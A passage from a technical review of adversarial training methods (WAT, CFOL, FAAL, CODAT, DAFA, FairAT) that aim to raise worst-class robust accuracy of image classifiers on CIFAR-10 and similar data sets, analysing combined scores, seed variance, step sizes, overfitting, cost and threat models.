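CODAT did better in the same experiments. Under AutoAttack, it raised worst-class accuracy on SVHN from 31.9% to 38.6% and lowered average accuracy from 47.3% to 46.3%. On STL-10, it raised worst-class accuracy from 5.8% to 13.3%, but average accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.5%, a much larger drop than on CIFAR-10. WAT lowered the average on STL-10 by about the same amount and raised the worst class slightly less.

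### Scores that combine the two accuracies

Because a gain in the worst class usually costs something on average, Li and Liu propose a single score for the trade. Write $A_{\text{wc}}$ and $\bar A$ for a method's worst-class and average robust accuracy, and $A_{\text{wc}}^0$ and $\bar A^0$ for those of the baseline. The score is the relative gain in the first minus the relative loss in the second:

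$$\rho=\frac{A_{\text{wc}}-A_{\text{wc}}^0}{A_{\text{wc}}^0}-\frac{\bar A^0-\bar A}{\bar A^0}$$

For WAT with ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, this is

$$\rho=\frac{30.1-21.7}{21.7}-\frac{48.64-46.04}{48.64}=0.387-0.053=0.334$$

In this case, dividing by the baseline makes one point of worst-class accuracy count as much as $48.64/21.7\approx2.2$ points of average accuracy. WAT could have lost almost 19 points of average accuracy and still had a positive score. Few people would accept that trade, and there is no reason in the score's definition to weight worst-class accuracy by 2.2 rather than 1 or 5.

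The rate also changes with the baseline, so the score of one method can vary a great deal between papers even when its accuracies don't. These are WAT's scores for the small networks under AutoAttack, worked out from the published accuracies:

| Experiments by | Baseline: average (worst class) | WAT: average (worst class) | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | TRADES: 49.5% (24.5%) | 46.8% (30.9%) | 0.21 |
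| Li and Liu | TRADES: 48.6% (21.7%) | 46.0% (30.1%) | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TRADES: 49.1% (20.7%) | 46.2% (30.7%) | 0.42 |
| Zhi and colleagues | Standard: 47.0% (18.8%) | 46.8% (30.9%) | 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Standard: 47.4% (12.9%) | 46.2% (30.7%) | 1.35 |

WAT's own worst-class accuracy varies by less than a point, but its score varies by a factor of more than six.

The score becomes meaningless when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is close to zero. On CIFAR-100, Li and Liu tested a version of FRL with the CW attack, which targets the margin between the true label and the highest-scoring wrong label. Worst-class accuracy rose from 1% to 2%, and average accuracy fell from 24.87% to 22.39%, giving a score of $1-0.100=0.900$. This gain of one correctly classified image in the worst class scored almost three times as high as WAT's gain of 84 images on CIFAR-10. The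 score is undefined when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 0%, as in Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

Zhi and colleagues introduce what they call the fairness elasticity coefficient (FEC). It divides the exponential of the relative gain by the exponential of the relative loss, which makes it simply

$$\mathrm{FEC}=e^{\rho}$$

The baseline has a coefficient of 1, and a value above 1 means the worst class gained more, in relative terms, than the average lost. For a given baseline, the coefficient ranks methods in the same order as Li and Liu's score, and the exponential only widens the gaps between high scores. With ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, CODAT's coefficient is 2.03 on CIFAR-10, where its worst class gained 135 correctly classified test images, and 2.81 on CIFAR-100, where it gained one.

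## How stable is the training in practice?

Pethick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with CFOL, three times each, using different random seeds. The table gives the mean robust accuracy under PGD-20 and its standard deviation across the three runs.

| | Standard | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 50.1% ± 0.1 |
| Weakest two classes | 25.4% ± 4.3 | 33.9% ± 4.0 |
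| Worst class | 20.7% ± 2.5 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

CFOL's average accuracy hardly changes from run to run, but its worst-class accuracy varies by several points. Its mean gain in worst-class accuracy over standard training is 10.2 points, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −1 to 21. CFOL also raised worst-class accuracy on the other data sets and networks that Pethick's team tried, which makes the gain more credible than it would be from these runs alone.

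The table doesn't show that CFOL is less stable than standard training. Each standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, and with so few, one estimate would be at least twice the other about 40% of the time even if the true spreads were equal. On clean images the order is reversed, with a worst-class standard deviation of 1.2 points for CFOL and 5.1 for standard training.

The average stayed steady between runs, so gains in some classes must have offset losses in others. If only the worst class had changed, its standard deviation of 5.2 points would have moved the average over the ten classes by about 0.5 points, several times what it actually moved.

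The main tables for WAT, FAAL and CODAT give one number per method, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025), who propose another method for reducing class gaps, do report CIFAR-10 results over multiple seeds.

### Noise in the class weights

Noisy loss estimates are an obvious suspect, but they probably matter little in CFOL. Take two classes whose training errors under attack differ by 0.2. At the usual step size of $2\times10^{-6}$, and with one score update per image, the gap between their scores grows by

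$$50{,}000\times 2\times10^{-6}\times 0.2=0.02$$

per epoch. If each class supplies a tenth of the images and the network misclassifies half of them, the random error in a class's score is only about 0.001 per epoch. The weights therefore move slowly and fairly smoothly. With a constant gap in error, one class's Hedge weight would be 1.02 times the other's after one epoch and 2.7 times after fifty.

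FAAL and CODAT are more exposed to noise because they compute new weights from every small batch. FAAL's best weights also lie on the edge of the allowed set no matter how little the class losses differ, so equally hard classes can get quite unequal weights in a single batch.

The tuning runs for LCVaR come close to testing the pure worst-class objective on single batches. With ten equal classes, $\alpha=0.1$ allows all the weight to fall on one class. Pethick and colleagues measured a worst-class accuracy of 15.9% at this setting and 12.5% at $\alpha=0.2$, both below the 20.7% mean for standard training. The looser settings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gave 18.9%, 24.4% and 17.6%. Each setting was run only once, so the variation among the looser settings may be due to chance. Still, the two strictest settings did worst, as one would expect if choosing the worst class from a small batch mostly amplifies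 noise.

WAT's 300 validation images per class give better estimates than a batch does, but they are the same images in every epoch, so the sampling error never averages out. If the TRADES loss had a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the validation losses of two equally hard classes would typically differ by about 0.08. After 100 epochs at a step size of 0.1, this would add up to a score gap of 0.8, giving one class more than twice the weight of the other. On CIFAR-100, where Li and Liu hold out only 30 images per class, the same calculation gives one class 13 times the weight of the other. The real effect should be smaller, because a class with extra weight tends to improve, which lowers its validation loss.

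### Weight that moves between similar classes

Zhi and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-18 under attack confuses cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another far more often than it confuses other classes. Improving the model on cats can therefore make it worse on dogs. The class weights then shift towards dogs, and the gains on cats reverse.

Hedge can turn this into a cycle because it adds up past losses. Suppose the error starts at 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs. In each round, Hedge updates the weights with a step size of 1. Training then lowers the error of the class with more weight by a tenth of the difference between the weights, and raises the other class's error by the same amount.

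| Round | Weight on cats | Error on cats | Error on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The cat and dog errors become equal just before round 5, but cats still have almost twice the weight of dogs because of their earlier losses, so training overshoots. The average error is 0.5 in every round, while the worst-class error swings between about 0.5 and 0.6. Stopping at round 5 instead of round 10 gives a much lower worst-class error with the same average.

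CFOL's three runs show the same combination of a steady average and a variable worst class. This is consistent with cycling, but confirming it would require the class weights over time for each run. The cycle should be weaker in real training because cross-entropy usually has larger gradients for the class that is doing worse, which narrows the gap between the two classes even at equal weights. FAAL and CODAT keep no running totals, so they avoid this kind of overshooting, but they are noisier.

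Pethick and colleagues also plot each class's robust accuracy on held-out images over the course of training. Birds, cats, deer and dogs are consistently the hard classes. With CFOL, and with the older method FOL, which weights individual images, class accuracies rise and fall instead of improving steadily. Both methods lose accuracy on airplanes at epoch 100, when the learning rate drops. Pethick and colleagues call this behaviour "curious" and don't explain it. The lower learning rate may let the network fit the reweighted training data more closely, and airplanes, an easy class, have little weight in that data.

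### Robust overfitting

Lowering the learning rate also triggers robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. According to Zhi and colleagues, the training loss keeps falling as the learning rate decays, while the test loss falls at first and then rises quickly. In the experiments by Bennouna and colleagues discussed earlier, robust overfitting lowered the robust accuracy of standard training by about 7 points.

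Class weights can make this worse. CFOL draws a heavily weighted class more often, which gives the network more chances to memorize its images. CFOL would then stop raising the class's weight, while WAT would raise it further because it uses validation losses. Those losses show more accurately which class is weak, but raising the weight may not help, since it only adds training on images the network has already memorized.

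The usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. Choosing the right epoch matters more when training continues for longer after the first drop in learning rate, because there is more time to overfit. This period lasts 100 epochs in the CFOL experiments and in FAAL's CIFAR-10 training from scratch, but only 25 in the CODAT experiments.

### How strongly should the weights react?

CFOL's mixing parameter $\gamma$ sets how much of the sampling is uniform. Pethick and colleagues tested three values with three seeds each:

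| Setting | Largest possible class weight | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.10 | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 2.5 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.19 | 51.1% ± 0.2 | 27.2% ± 3.3 |
| $\gamma=0.7$ | 0.37 | 50.9% ± 0.4 | 29.7% ± 1.4 |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.55 | 50.1% ± 0.1 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

Mild reweighting achieves most of the gain. At $\gamma=0.9$, the worst class gains 6.5 points and the average loses 0.5. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 adds another 3.7 points for the worst class and reduces the average by a further 1.0. The standard error of that 3.7-point difference is about 3.5 points, so the extra gain is uncertain, but the further drop in the average is well measured.

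Li and Liu tested WAT with different step sizes and got these results under AutoAttack. The second column gives the ratio between two classes' weights after ten epochs if their validation losses differ by 0.5 throughout.

| Step size | Weight ratio after ten epochs | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no reweighting | 1 | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 47.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.28 | 47.1% | 28.1% |
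| 0.1 | 1.65 | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 44.0% | 31.1% |

Raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 increases worst-class accuracy by 7.5 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.6. Raising it again to 0.5 adds 1.0 point to the worst class and lowers the average by a further 2.1. The worst class also does slightly worse under the CW attack at 0.5, and its accuracy on clean images falls from 69.5% to 67.3%. A step size of 0.1 looks like a sensible upper limit for this network, though the comparison uses one run per setting.

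For CFOL, step sizes of 1, 2, 5 and 10 millionths gave worst-class accuracies of 27.0%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 28.5% under PGD-20. Average accuracy fell steadily from 50.8% to 49.3% as the step size increased. The differences in worst-class accuracy might be due to random seeds alone, which supports the authors' view that CFOL is fairly robust to the step size, but also means the sweep can't identify the best one. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, choosing the best of four equally good settings would overstate worst-class accuracy by about 5 points on average. Here the three-seed mean at the chosen setting was 30.8%, so the overstatement was probably small.

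These step sizes are far smaller than the convergence theorem suggests. Pethick and colleagues infer that the theorem's limit on total errors doesn't hold for every sequence of classes, and they use small steps to keep the sampling only mildly uneven at first. With the theorem's step size, calculated earlier as about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, an error gap of 0.2 would add 1.2 to the score gap each epoch. The weights would then concentrate within a few epochs, before the network had learned much.

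The right step size also depends on the amount of data. On Imagenette, where training has about a fifth as many steps as on CIFAR-10, the CFOL experiments used a step size 2.5 times larger. On STL-10 they kept the CIFAR-10 step size. An STL-10 epoch has a tenth as many images, so the weights move about a tenth as far per epoch. Anyone using CFOL on a small data set should check that the weights move away from the uniform distribution at all.

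Zhi and colleagues tried 20 values of CODAT's radius, from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius increased, average robust accuracy fell throughout, while worst-class accuracy rose and then fell. The negative weights described earlier may contribute to the later fall, since with ten classes and a radius of 2.0, at least one class nearly always has a negative weight.

### Which stabilizers have been tested?

| Stabilizer | How it acts | Evidence |
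|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixing (CFOL) | Keeps every class in training and limits the loss estimates | Three settings, three seeds each |
| Validation losses (WAT) | Count errors that memorization hides | No comparison with training losses |
| Bounded margin loss (FAAL) | Keeps a few very confident errors from dominating a class's average | Compared with cross-entropy on one network |
| Reweighting only after epoch 100 (FAAL) | Lets the network learn all classes first | No comparison in the main experiments |
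| Radius raised in stages (FAAL) | Makes the first change in the weights smaller | No comparison in the main experiments |
| Parameter averaging (FAAL) | Smooths out differences between successive updates | No comparison in the main experiments |
| Adversarial weight perturbation (FAAL) | Favours parameters where small changes barely raise the loss | Compared with and without it on four networks |

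When Zhang and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 from scratch, they turn on the reweighting and the parameter averaging after epoch 100, when the learning rate drops to a tenth. They use a radius of 0.25 at first and raise it to 0.5 after epoch 150, when the learning rate drops again. A radius of 0.25 limits the weight of any single class to about 0.36 or 0.42, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, and a radius of 0.5 limits it to about 0.50 or 0.57. Because these changes coincide, the results don't show which of them matter.

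FAAL achieved large worst-class gains in two epochs of fine-tuning, so a network doesn't need reweighting from the beginning. This indirectly supports starting late, but it doesn't show that early reweighting does harm. WAT and CFOL both reweight from the start, although CFOL's tiny step size makes its start very gradual.

Parameter averaging keeps a second copy of the network, $\bar\theta$, and moves it a little towards the current parameters after each update:

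$$\bar\theta\leftarrow a\,\bar\theta+(1-a)\,\theta$$

with $a$ slightly below 1. If some batches push the network towards cats and others towards dogs, the pushes partly cancel in the copy. In the 20-round example, averaging over a full cycle would give both classes an error of about 0.5. Real cycles may last much longer than the averaging does, in which case it would remove only the noise between batches.

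Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original parameters. In the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning results given earlier, adding AWP to FAAL raised both average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack on all four networks, while average clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, AWP raised average robust accuracy but left the worst class at 2%. These results are good evidence that AWP improves robust accuracy, but testing whether it makes results more repeatable would require training with several seeds, both with and without AWP.

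### Computing cost

Zhang and colleagues timed five methods on the same graphics card, using a small residual network and the same number of training samples. FRL and CFA are the two competing class-reweighting methods mentioned earlier.

| Method | Minutes per epoch, CIFAR-10 | Minutes per epoch, CIFAR-100 | Weights change | Validation set for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 2.63 | 2.68 | Never | No |
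| FAAL | 2.69 | 2.73 | Every batch | No |
| FRL | 2.73 | 2.80 | Every epoch | Yes |
| CFA | 2.75 | 2.78 | Every epoch | Yes |
| WAT | 2.88 | 3.00 | Every epoch | Yes |

FAAL adds about 2% to the training time of TRADES, and WAT adds 10% to 12%. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, FAAL takes 12 extra minutes and WAT takes 50. Running two more seeds adds far more time, since it triples the total.

CFOL and CODAT aren't in the table, but their extra steps take little compute. AWP needs roughly one more gradient computation per update, compared with the ten in a ten-step attack, and parameter averaging needs memory for a second copy of the network.

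WAT's validation set uses 6% of the training images on both data sets. FAAL doesn't need one to set its weights, but choosing which epoch to keep still requires held-out images. FAAL therefore frees those images for training only if the practitioner keeps the last epoch or has other held-out images to choose with.

### What to log during training

The class weights are the first thing to record, once per epoch for WAT and CFOL. For FAAL and CODAT, the mean and spread of each weight over the epoch's batches are more useful than single values. The step size is probably too large if the weights of two similar classes rise and fall in turn, and it may be too small if the weights stay near uniform. CODAT's log should also include the number of negative weights.

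Comparing each class's robust accuracy on training and held-out images, with the same attack every time, also helps to show whether a weak class could gain from more weight or needs stronger regularization or more data. A confusion matrix would show whether a gain for cats came with more dogs misclassified as cats. PGD is fast enough for these regular checks, and the practitioner can save AutoAttack for the model they keep.

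Comparing methods requires several seeds, and three are often too few. If each method's worst-class accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two three-seed means has a standard error of about 4 points. FAAL's reported lead over WAT is about 3 points. Detecting a difference of that size at two standard errors would take about 22 seeds per method, or about six if the standard deviation were 2.5 points.

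## When is the worst class the right target?

The case for targeting the worst class is strongest when an attacker can choose which class to attack. The attacker can then succeed at the error rate of the weakest class, rather than the average error rate they would get without that choice.

### The attacker who chooses the class

The worst-class objective matches one threat model exactly. In this model, the attacker knows which class is weakest and picks it. The attacker then gets a random image of that class and applies the most harmful perturbation within the limit. Any wrong label counts as a success, and success is worth the same in every class. Under the zero-one loss, the attacker's success rate is $\max_k R_k(\theta)$, which is what worst-class training minimizes.

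An attacker could guess the weakest class of a CIFAR-10 model without any access to the model, because it was cat in most of the public models that Shah and colleagues scored. Pethick and colleagues cite an attack by Tian and colleagues (2021) designed to widen the gap between classes.

The other conditions are more restrictive. If the attacker can also choose the image, high worst-class accuracy offers little protection, because even a class with 70% robust accuracy contains many images on which an attack works. Choosing the class but not the image is plausible for physical objects, since someone can decide to tamper with a stop sign but can't control the angle and light in which a car's camera sees it. However, a sticker on the sign is a different kind of change from a small shift in every pixel.

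An attacker may also want one particular wrong label. Worst-class accuracy groups errors by the true class, so it doesn't measure how often the network labels other animals "cat". If a network becomes more robust on cats by answering "cat" more often, an attacker can more easily get it to label other animals "cat".

In practice, only some attackers may be able to choose. If a share $q$ of them can, and the classes are equally common, the overall success rate is

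$$q\,\max_k R_k+(1-q)\,\bar R$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. This is the objective that CFOL's uniform mixing produces, with $\gamma=1-q$. The usual setting of $\gamma=1/2$ therefore suits a situation where half of the attackers can choose the class.

The same formula gives a break-even value of $q$ for any trained network. With ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy by 8.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.0. It therefore reduces the overall success rate if $q$ is above $2.0/(8.1+2.0)$, or about 20%. For WAT, compared with TRADES, the break-even value is about 24%. Unlike Li and Liu's score, this comparison doesn't divide by the baseline's accuracy.

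Another argument for targeting the worst class is that some systems can't tolerate failure on any class. Pethick and colleagues compare a classifier to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. But with a worst-class robust accuracy of 30% to 37%, these networks still misclassify about two-thirds of the weakest class's examples under attack. A system that needs every class to be robust can't rely on any of them, whichever objective they were trained with.

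### When an average or a cost-weighted objective fits better

If nobody can choose the class, the right objective is the average $\sum_k\pi_kR_k$, where $\pi_k$ is how often class $k$ occurs in use. This may differ from its share of the training data. If errors on class $k$ cost $c_k$, the objective becomes $\sum_k\pi_kc_kR_k$. For an attacker who chooses the class and wants to do as much damage as possible, it is

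$$\min_\theta\max_k\;c_kR_k(\theta)$$

Suppose an error on a stop sign does 10 units of damage, an error on a parking sign does 1, and the robust errors are 0.1 and 0.6. The expected damage per attack is then 1.0 for stop signs and 0.6 for parking signs, so an attacker who maximizes expected damage would target stop signs. The plain worst-class objective would put the weight on parking signs, which could increase the error on stop signs.

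The common example of a car that never recognizes stop signs is therefore partly an argument about how harmful different errors are, since missing a stop sign is dangerous whether or not stop signs are the weakest class. Hedge can account for unequal harm if the trainer multiplies each class's loss by a factor $c_k$, both when updating the class weights and when training the network. Agreeing on the values of $c_k$ is harder, and setting them all equal is also a choice about how much each error matters.

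### What if a class is hard for every model?

Some classes may have a high robust risk whatever the trainer does. Extra weight on such a class takes accuracy from the others and achieves little. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each distribution's risk with the lowest risk that any available model reaches on it. The difference is called the regret or excess risk. (This regret compares models, whereas the regret in online learning compares sequences of choices.) With classes as the distributions, the objective is

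$$\min_\theta\max_k\Big[R_k(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_k(\theta')\Big]$$

Take two classes and a choice between two networks:

| Network | Error on cats | Error on trucks | Worst error | Excess error on cats | Excess error on trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.30 |

The worst-class objective selects B, which is 3 points better than A on cats but 30 points worse on trucks. Minimax regret selects A, whose largest excess error is 0.03. Later work, such as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), is on faster algorithms for this kind of objective.

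The example works only because there are just two candidates. A neural network can also learn to answer "cat" for every image, which gives it zero error on cats under any attack. The same is true of every other class, so the lowest possible risk for each class is zero. Minimax regret subtracts that zero from each class's risk, so it becomes the worst-class objective again. If the trainer could also pick "always cat" or "always truck" in the example, the excess errors would equal the errors themselves, and the choice would go back to B.

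Considering mixtures of classes doesn't help either. For weights $w$, the excess risk is

$$\sum_kw_kR_k(\theta)-V(w),\qquad V(w)=\min_{\theta'}\sum_kw_kR_k(\theta')$$

$V$ is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, so the excess risk is convex in $w$. A convex function on the simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, where all the weight is on one class and $V$ is zero. Minimizing the maximum regret can therefore differ from minimizing the worst-class risk only if the set of allowed weights excludes the corners, as the sets in FAAL and CODAT do at their usual CIFAR-10 settings. Alternatively, the trainer could compare the error on each class with the error on that class in a set of reference networks that all perform reasonably well on average.

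Even then, regret can favour a bad model. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Minimax regret selects the second model, despite its risk of 0.9. Regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model, which is useless on the other distribution, and the third model's regret there is slightly higher than the second model's. DRO selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

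Excess risk also doesn't fit an attacker who chooses the class, because that attacker benefits from every error, including those no model could avoid. Regret is more suitable when the goal is to do about as well as possible on every class, given how hard each one is.

Cats are hard to classify robustly largely because of the other labels in the data set. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five classes at a time. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy when the other four classes were animals, but the highest when the same cat images were used with four non-animal classes, including vehicles.

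More data can also help. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a large network that Pang and colleagues (2022) had trained with a million extra images from a generative model. Under AutoAttack, it reached 61.0% average and 33.8% worst-class accuracy. FAAL reached about the same worst-class accuracy with a smaller network and only the original images. The networks also differ in size and loss, so the extra images may not explain the whole result, but the weakest class could clearly improve without class weights.

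### Closing the gap by lowering the strong classes

A network can also become more even by getting worse on its best classes. Li and Liu compared WAT with cost-sensitive learning, a method that Benz and colleagues (2020) took over from work on data sets with unequal class sizes. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the CW attack, with the published variances converted to standard deviations:

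| Method | Average | Worst class | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50.4% | 24.1% | 16.4 points |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 41.6% | 31.3% | 5.2 points |
| WAT | 47.6% | 33.3% | 12.1 points |

Cost-sensitive learning has by far the most even accuracies. The worst class gained 7.2 points over TRADES, but the other nine classes lost an average of at least 10.6 points each. WAT has higher average and worst-class accuracy, so there is no reason to prefer cost-sensitive learning here unless evenness is valuable in itself.

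The variance across classes is a poor target because a network that fails on every image has a variance of zero. The worst-class objective never rewards a drop in the strong classes, since lowering their accuracy can't raise the minimum. But without limits on the class weights, it doesn't penalize the drop either, as long as those classes stay above the worst one. To discourage such drops, the trainer could set limits on the weights, or could break ties by maximizing the second-lowest accuracy among networks with the same lowest accuracy, then the third-lowest, and so on.

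### Mislabelled images

If some training labels are wrong, a class can have a high loss because the network predicts the correct labels. Agarwal and Zhang show how a worst-case objective can favor a noisy distribution at the expense of a noiseless one. In their example, one distribution always yields the value 0.1, and another yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, while 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst loss is lower by 0.03, although this raises the loss on the noiseless distribution by 0.21. Most of the second distribution's loss is unavoidable, since even the best prediction has a loss of 0.25 there.

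Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 training images labelled "cat" actually show dogs. A network that recognized every animal perfectly would still have a 10% error rate on this class, and CFOL would keep raising the class's weight. At the maximum weight of 0.55, the mislabelled images would make up 5.5% of all images drawn for training instead of 1%. The network would have more chances to memorize them and could learn to call some dogs cats.

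Weighting a whole class spreads the weight over correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones, while methods that weight single images, such as FOL, can put it directly on the mislabelled ones. WAT's held-out images don't solve the problem of wrong labels, because they come from the same data and probably have the same share of them. Before giving a class a very large weight, it makes sense to look at the images in it that the network misclassifies without any attack.

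### Methods based on other diagnoses

Worst-class accuracy can be the right thing to measure even if minimizing the worst-class loss isn't the best way to raise it. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 report worst-class accuracy as a main result but optimize a different objective in training.

**Similar classes.** Lee and colleagues start from the observation, also made by Zhi and colleagues, that models confuse similar animals. In CIFAR-10, a class's robust accuracy correlates strongly with its average distance from the other classes, but not with the variance within the class. They also prove, for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes, that the harder class's error and the gap between the two classes' errors both shrink as the classes move apart. If most errors lie along the boundary between cats and dogs, moving that boundary slightly helps cats more than moving the boundary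 between cats and trucks a long way.

Their method, distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA), first trains with TRADES for 70 epochs. It then computes $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. For each pair in which $i$ is the harder class, it transfers a weight of

$$\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

from $j$ to $i$, starting from a weight of 1 for every class. Suppose cat images get an average probability of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.02 for "truck", and the network gives dogs and trucks 0.50 and 0.75 for their own labels. With $\lambda=1$, cats take 0.125 from dogs but only 0.015 from trucks. The resulting weight multiplies both the clean loss and the perturbation limit in training. Considering only these two transfers, cats would train with a limit of 9.1/255 and dogs with 7/255.

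DAFA raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which alone raised worst-class accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 23.6% for the perturbation limits alone. Because DAFA computes its weights only once, it can't cycle between cats and dogs as Hedge can, but it also can't adjust if dogs become the worst class.

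Jin and colleagues found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on training images isn't necessarily the lowest on test images. Fine-tuning with FAAL or FRL made the training and test class accuracies agree less. These findings are a direct objection to basing class weights on training losses, as CFOL and FAAL do. Jin and colleagues also criticize WAT on these grounds, but WAT sets its weights from held-out images.

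Their alternative works with the robust confusion matrix $C$. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $j$ that the network assigns to class $i$, with zeros on the diagonal. Each column adds up to the robust error of one class, so the largest column sum is the worst-class error. Jin and colleagues add a penalty on the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The derivative of this norm is

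$$\frac{\partial\|C\|_2}{\partial C_{ij}}=u_iv_j$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the unit vectors that belong to the largest stretch. The penalty therefore weights each kind of confusion separately, and it acts most strongly within groups of classes that the network often confuses with one another. Because the entries of $C$ count errors and have no useful gradient, the method applies these weights to a smooth loss on the misclassified images.

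The spectral norm can be a loose guide to the worst-class error. That error is at most $\nu$ times the norm, and $\nu$ can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, or 3.16 for ten classes. Jin and colleagues found an average $\nu$ of 1.06 and a maximum of 1.16 in a million random matrices. But random matrices tend to have similar column sums, and the method is meant for networks whose errors are uneven across classes. If only one class had errors, spread equally over the nine wrong labels, $\nu$ would have to be 3.

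In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) looked at individual images and found that hard ones, those with high cross-entropy, show in more detail where the class gaps come from. Before each epoch, their method, FairAT, runs the training set through the current network, selects the images with the highest cross-entropy, and alters them with data augmentation such as Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. The network then trains on these altered images together with the rest. This adds variety to the hard images, whereas weighting would only make them count more.

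FairAT raised both average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the weighting methods rarely do. On SVHN, with the same small network, it beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 5.0 points in average accuracy and 13.4 points in worst-class accuracy. The extra variety from augmentation may reduce overfitting, which would also help average accuracy. FairAT takes more computation to train, and the publisher's press release, *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples* (Frontiers Journals, 2025), lists reducing that computation as future work.

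### Were the comparisons fair?

The table shows results for small residual networks on CIFAR-10. DAFA's figures come from a different strong attack, adaptive AutoAttack, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | TRADES baseline: average (worst class) | Method: average (worst class) | Main methods in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFA | 49.8% (21.3%) | 49.1% (30.5%) | WAT |
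| Spectral penalty | 49.1% (20.7%) | 49.7% (34.9%) | WAT, FAAL |
| FairAT | 47.7% (17.3%) | 48.7% (26.7%) | None |

None of these comparisons includes CFOL or CODAT. Lee and colleagues ran WAT themselves and got 46.3% average and 28.6% worst-class accuracy. They used each method's original code, so the training settings may differ, but an appendix compares the methods in a common setting. They averaged over three seeds and the last five epochs of each run, which makes their figures steadier than most. If the published standard deviations describe the spread between seeds, DAFA's 2.0-point lead in worst-class accuracy is about two standard errors. Its 2.8-point lead in average accuracy is much more certain.

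Jin and colleagues followed the training schedule that Zhang and colleagues used for FAAL. Their figures for WAT and FAAL are identical to those in the FAAL paper, so they probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. The spectral penalty beats FAAL in the worst class by 1.2 points, or 12 test images, which is well within sampling error.

The spectral penalty's advantage over FAAL is clearer in average accuracy than in worst-class accuracy. After two epochs of fine-tuning the large TRADES network, the spectral penalty reached 53.5% average and 36.3% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.9% and 35.3% for plain FAAL. When FAAL also used adversarial weight perturbation, the difference in average accuracy shrank to 1.0 point.
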